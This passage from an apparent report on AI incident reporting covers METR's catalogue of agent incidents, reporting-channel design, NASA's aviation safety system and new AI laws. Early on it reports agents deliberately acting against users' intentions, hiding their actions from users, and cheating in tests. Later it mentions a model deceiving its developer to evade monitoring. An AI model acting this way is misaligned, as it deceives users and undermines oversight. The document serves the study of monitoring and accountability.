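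A staff survey in the same assessment shows how a zero can come about. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of them (31%) had originally said this was likely or already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, but METR worried that the follow-up put pressure on them. Even without that problem, zero out of 16 randomly chosen employees would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff thinking the model could do this.

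### What METR's catalogue can show

METR's catalogue of agent incidents held 44 cases in June 2026 and is still growing. Its sources differ greatly in how they disclose incidents.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of AI systems' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's published documentation on its models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

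Seven times as many incidents come from Anthropic's publications as from OpenAI's. This reflects what the two companies published and doesn't show whose agents misbehave more. Similarly, 13 of Anthropic's 21 cases involve Mythos Preview and only one involves Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show that Mythos Preview misbehaves more. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, but it included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Dividing the 44 incidents by any measure of use would therefore give a meaningless rate.

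The catalogue shows that agents have deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and METR believes that most of the publicly documented cases occurred in real use. In five of the 44 cases, METR found that the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. Such cases are a reason to assume a low probability that users will report this kind of behaviour.

No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is true of the incidents in the catalogue, but it can't be extended to all incidents, because one that left no evidence could not have been included. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

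## Designing a reporting channel whose data can be used

A company that opens a reporting channel can avoid much of the guesswork in these estimates by recording how much people use the product, when the reporting form changes and how readily users report incidents. It has to start early, because nobody can reconstruct most of these figures afterwards.

Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people affected by a particular AI system report their own experiences, an administrator analyses the reports together, and certain results lead to action. They know of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

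Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine US industries and identified seven design choices. These are the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, how anonymous reporters are, and what happens after a report.

A reporting channel's goal affects most of its other design choices. People describe their own mistakes more freely if nobody will punish them, but a regulator that wants to hold someone responsible needs names and evidence. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, and they suggest a separate channel for each.

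### Who runs the channel and who may report

The company behind an AI system knows how much people use it and when each version came out, so it can calculate rates, but it can also withhold unwelcome results. A hospital that uses another company's software to write up consultations knows how much its staff use it and can put pressure on the supplier. An outside charity has little data beyond the reports unless the company shares its usage figures. Charities also depend on grants, and if the money runs out, the channel may close and end the data series.

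Who runs the channel also affects who reports. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. The few who report to an agency are probably not typical of consumers who have a problem.

If only users may report, the exposure is easy to define, but the channel will miss harm to others, such as the girls in Almendralejo. If the channel instead accepts reports from anyone and records each reporter's role, analysts can calculate rates from users' reports and use the rest to find failures.

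Additional groups of reporters can also provide detail about known incidents. In US data on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff sent 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that came from other sources. Overlaps like these can help estimate how many incidents nobody reported.

### Where the button sits and what the form contains

A button under every answer makes reporting easy and links each report to a particular answer, but it works less well for harm that builds up slowly. Dai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot calling someone's partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The channel needs a separate form for such cases, and analysts should count them per user rather than per conversation. If the operator advertises the form on social media, the number of reports will also depend on who sees the advertisements.

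Each compulsory question will put some people off reporting, probably including many who are busy or less skilled, so the software should fill in any information it already has.

| Field | Who supplies it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, product and language | Software | Matching incidents to the right exposure |
| Time of the event and of the report | Software, or the user for older events | Spotting old incidents that people report after publicity |
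| Transcript | Software, with the user's permission | Checking the report and finding duplicates |
| Severity | User, then staff | Separate reporting probabilities for mild and serious harm |
| Reporter's role | User | Separating users from relatives and other people |

The form should accept a range of dates as well as a single date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm to families ended. Paeth and colleagues also found that reports on similar self-driving car accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell the accidents apart.

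Near misses need their own category. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A company can learn a lot from such events, but if it counts them with harmful incidents, a campaign to encourage near-miss reports will look like a rise in harm.

### Protection, rewards and action

Fear keeps many people from reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. They may act differently in practice, but their answers suggest that legal protection could change who reports as well as how many do.

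Anonymous reporting protects reporters better than confidential reporting, but staff can't ask an anonymous reporter questions or easily tell whether one person sent ten reports. In a confidential system, staff know who the reporter is and remove the name before sharing the report. Confidential reporting therefore preserves more of the information analysts need to verify reports and remove duplicates.

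Dai and colleagues mention paying people whose reports prove correct. Payment would probably attract skilled people who search for failures. Their reports are useful for finding faults, but analysts should leave them out of incident rates because they don't come from ordinary use. Publishing summaries of recent reports may also encourage others to report, though perhaps mainly about problems the summaries already describe.

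The operator should decide in advance which findings it will act on. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes individual complaints to banks, which have to respond. Researchers have found worrying patterns across these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing them together. Health officials, by contrast, monitor VAERS for side effects that are unusually frequent across many reports.

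An AI company could investigate after one verified report of a dangerous answer, order an audit when a group is overrepresented in the reports, and withdraw a feature when the audited incident rate exceeds a limit. Setting these thresholds before the data arrive stops the company from moving them afterwards. The company should also tell people what it did about their reports, because those who never see a result may stop reporting, and the number of reports would then fall even though safety had not improved.

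### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known voluntary system comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, started a reporting programme in April 1975 and handed it to the space agency NASA that August. The FAA had recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA can't punish pilots, and it doesn't let its analysts also work for the FAA or an airline.

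The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement cases. It also waives the penalty for a violation that someone has reported, but NASA lists four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It doesn't fall under Section 609 of the Federal Aviation Act, which covers doubts about a person's competence.
3. The FAA has not found the reporter guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
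4. The reporter sent the report within ten days of the event.

Accidents and crimes receive no protection, and NASA forwards such reports to the authorities with the reporter's name.

These rules give pilots a strong reason to report within ten days if they think they have broken a regulation, but less reason if they merely saw something odd. The FAA acknowledges that people may report to reduce their own culpability, but believes this is becoming less common. The system excludes accidents, so nobody can use its data to calculate the ratio of near misses to accidents.

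NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives over 10,000 reports a month and has collected more than 2.3 million, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Fewer than 20% of the reports enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so a search of the database doesn't even show how many reports people sent.

NASA says in *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports, and it attaches a warning to collections of them. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* describes the warning in a set of 50 drone reports. People chose to submit the reports, which makes it difficult to infer from them how common a problem is. The FAA also advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, because awareness of the system and motivation to report vary. It recommends using them to identify hazards that need further analysis.

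NASA also tried to measure how often unsafe events occur by surveying pilots. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that voluntary reports can't provide statistically valid measures of safety. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the council concluded nobody should use the survey's results to measure rates or trends either.

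The council, part of the National Academies, found that many pilots had given implausibly high numbers of events, flights or hours. They also seemed to round their answers, and asking them to consult their logbooks could have reduced this. The GAO, a congressional watchdog, considered the survey a successful proof of concept but said it needed revisions before anyone restarted it. An AI company can avoid some of these errors by taking the number of conversations from its logs instead of asking users to remember it.

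### Records that make rates possible

Aviation has good exposure figures, such as flights and flying hours, but NASA's reports don't reveal what share of unsafe events people report. Most AI channels publish neither quantity. An operator that wants to calculate rates should keep five kinds of record:

1. *Exposure*, as daily counts of conversations and users by model version, product, language and user group. The company can keep these counts after it deletes the conversations.
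2. *Changes to the channel*, with dates, including a new form, a moved button, different screening rules, a news story or a campaign.
3. *Random prompts*, which invite randomly chosen users to report a problem.
4. *Duplicates*, with the time of each report and a code for the reporter. Staff should merge repeat reports when counting incidents but keep the originals, because the repeats show how readily people report.
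5. *Random audits*, repeated regularly.

An analyst can use the dates in the second record to identify when a trend may have broken, but not how much the reporting probability changed. Random prompts can help measure that change.

### How a random prompt measures willingness to report

A company could ask users at the end of a random 1% of conversations whether anything went wrong. Users in the other 99% would have only the usual report button. Staff would verify all reports in the same way, without knowing which users had been asked.

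| | Conversations | Verified incidents reported | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button only | 99 million | 990 | 10 |
| Button and question | 1 million | 60 | 60 |

Because the company chose the conversations at random and asked only at the end, both groups should have nearly the same incident rate. Asking therefore made users about six times as likely to report an incident.

This also puts an upper limit on the reporting probability for the button alone. Even if users who saw the question had reported every incident, users with only the button would have reported one in six, or 17%. Allowing for chance raises the limit to about 22%. The true figure could be much lower, because many people will ignore the question and others won't have noticed the harm. Estimating the true figure still requires an audit.

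The company can also compare groups. Suppose teenagers account for a quarter of the conversations in both rows of the table:

| | Reported per million, button only | Reported per million, with question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 10 | 120 | 12 |
| Adults | 10 | 40 | 4 |

If teenagers and adults report the same share of incidents when asked, teenagers suffer three times as many incidents per conversation as adults and are only a third as likely to report one without being asked. The button reports alone would suggest that the two groups suffer equally. The question produced only 30 reports from each group, so the threefold difference could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 5 times from chance alone. An audit could test whether the two groups do report the same share of incidents when asked.

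Repeating the experiment every month makes trends easier to interpret. If button reports double to 20 per million after a news story while prompted reports stay at 60, people have probably become more willing to use the button. If both double, a rise in incidents is the more likely explanation, unless the story also affected how people answer the question.

Voluntary aviation programmes could use such a test. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines, shows that reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that winter weather, better safety or lower participation could explain the fall. Surveying randomly chosen crews after their flights would help show whether participation had dropped.

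The share of respondents who report harm is still not an incident rate, because harmed users may be more likely to answer than others.

### What the new AI laws will provide

The new AI laws will produce reports from companies, but few figures that an analyst could turn into a rate.

| Law | Who must report | What becomes public | Usage figures required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or use the systems | No duty to publish the reports | No |
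| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Companies that provide the models | No duty to publish the reports | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A yearly summary from 2027 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A few leading developers | No duty to publish the reports | No |

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Large numbers of serious-incident reports about these systems are therefore unlikely before then. The postponement doesn't cover general-purpose models.

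Mengesha and colleagues point out that, in the EU, companies send reports on high-risk systems to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models to the EU AI Office. Nobody has to combine them. The definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Companies must also monitor their products after release, but neither the Act nor the accompanying code of practice prescribes a method of analysis. A company could use random audits and prompts.

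California's law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report must give the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must also provide a channel for members of the public, who will rarely have the evidence for such a report, such as evidence that a model deceived its developer to evade monitoring. This channel may therefore receive many complaints that fall outside the law.

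Neither California nor New York has to publish individual reports, but from 2027 the Californian office must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information. Both laws cover such extreme events that the annual count may well be zero or close to it. The summary could show that a serious event occurred, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of ordinary chatbot failures.

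Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with compulsory AI incident reporting as of May 2026. Wei and Heim also include China, where rules from 2023 require AI services to accept complaints from users and report illegal content to the government. Because these reports cover illegal content rather than harm, their counts would not be comparable with the EU's.

### Compulsory, voluntary or both

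Compulsory reporting makes most sense for severe harm, which companies have good reasons to hide. Having to report may also improve their behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Kesari measured complaints rather than thefts, so the drop reflects fewer thefts only if people remained equally willing to complain.

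Companies can avoid a reporting duty by exploiting its definitions. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Carmakers have also told the federal road safety agency that a problem was not a safety defect. An AI law that leaves "serious" vague would let companies do the same, so two companies with equally safe products could report very different numbers of incidents.

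Voluntary systems are better suited to near misses and to explaining why something went wrong, but they need people's trust. The US rail regulator modeled its own system on aviation's and also had NASA run it, yet only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. Wei and Heim expect similar difficulties with AI, where developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

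*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, and having an independent agency investigate major incidents. The three kinds of report would cover different events, and common definitions would make them easier to compare. Without common definitions, reporting can become fragmented, as in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

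A mixed system seems best, as long as people can volunteer information about their own mistakes without exposing themselves to punishment. But adding channels won't produce an incident rate. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* presents voluntary reports as a complement to compulsory, statistical and monitoring data. For AI, the statistical data would have to come from exposure records and random audits, which the new laws don't require.

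### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can use this table to check whether a set of reports supports the claim that someone has based on it.

| Use of the reports | Conditions it needs | Signs that a condition has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a failure exists | One report that someone can verify | The company's logs contain no matching conversation, or the full transcript contradicts the report |
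| Find unknown failures | People can notice the failure and reach the channel, and staff read the reports | An audit or lawsuit reveals a common failure that no report mentioned |
| Find a signal from the mix of complaints | A suitable comparison group, and no special publicity for one problem | The signal disappears when the analyst excludes reports sent after a news story or changes the comparison group |
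| Compare groups or products | Exposure for each, and a justified limit on differences in reporting | A plausible difference in readiness to report would explain the whole gap |
| Compare model versions | Similar users and tasks, and the same channel and screening | The company moved the button on release day, or users chose their own version |
| Follow a trend | Exposure for every period, and a stable or measured reporting probability | Button reports rise while prompted reports stay level, or many new reports describe old incidents |
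| Estimate an absolute rate | Exposure, verified incidents without duplicates, and a measured reporting probability | The reporting probability comes from another product or an old version, or the interval reflects only the number of reports |
| Estimate unreported incidents from repeats or overlaps | Independent reports or lists, and reliable matching | Most repeats follow one viral post, or both lists rely on the same news articles |
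| Treat silence as evidence of safety | Enough opportunities for harm, and a known chance that someone would report it | A search of old records finds incidents that nobody had reported |
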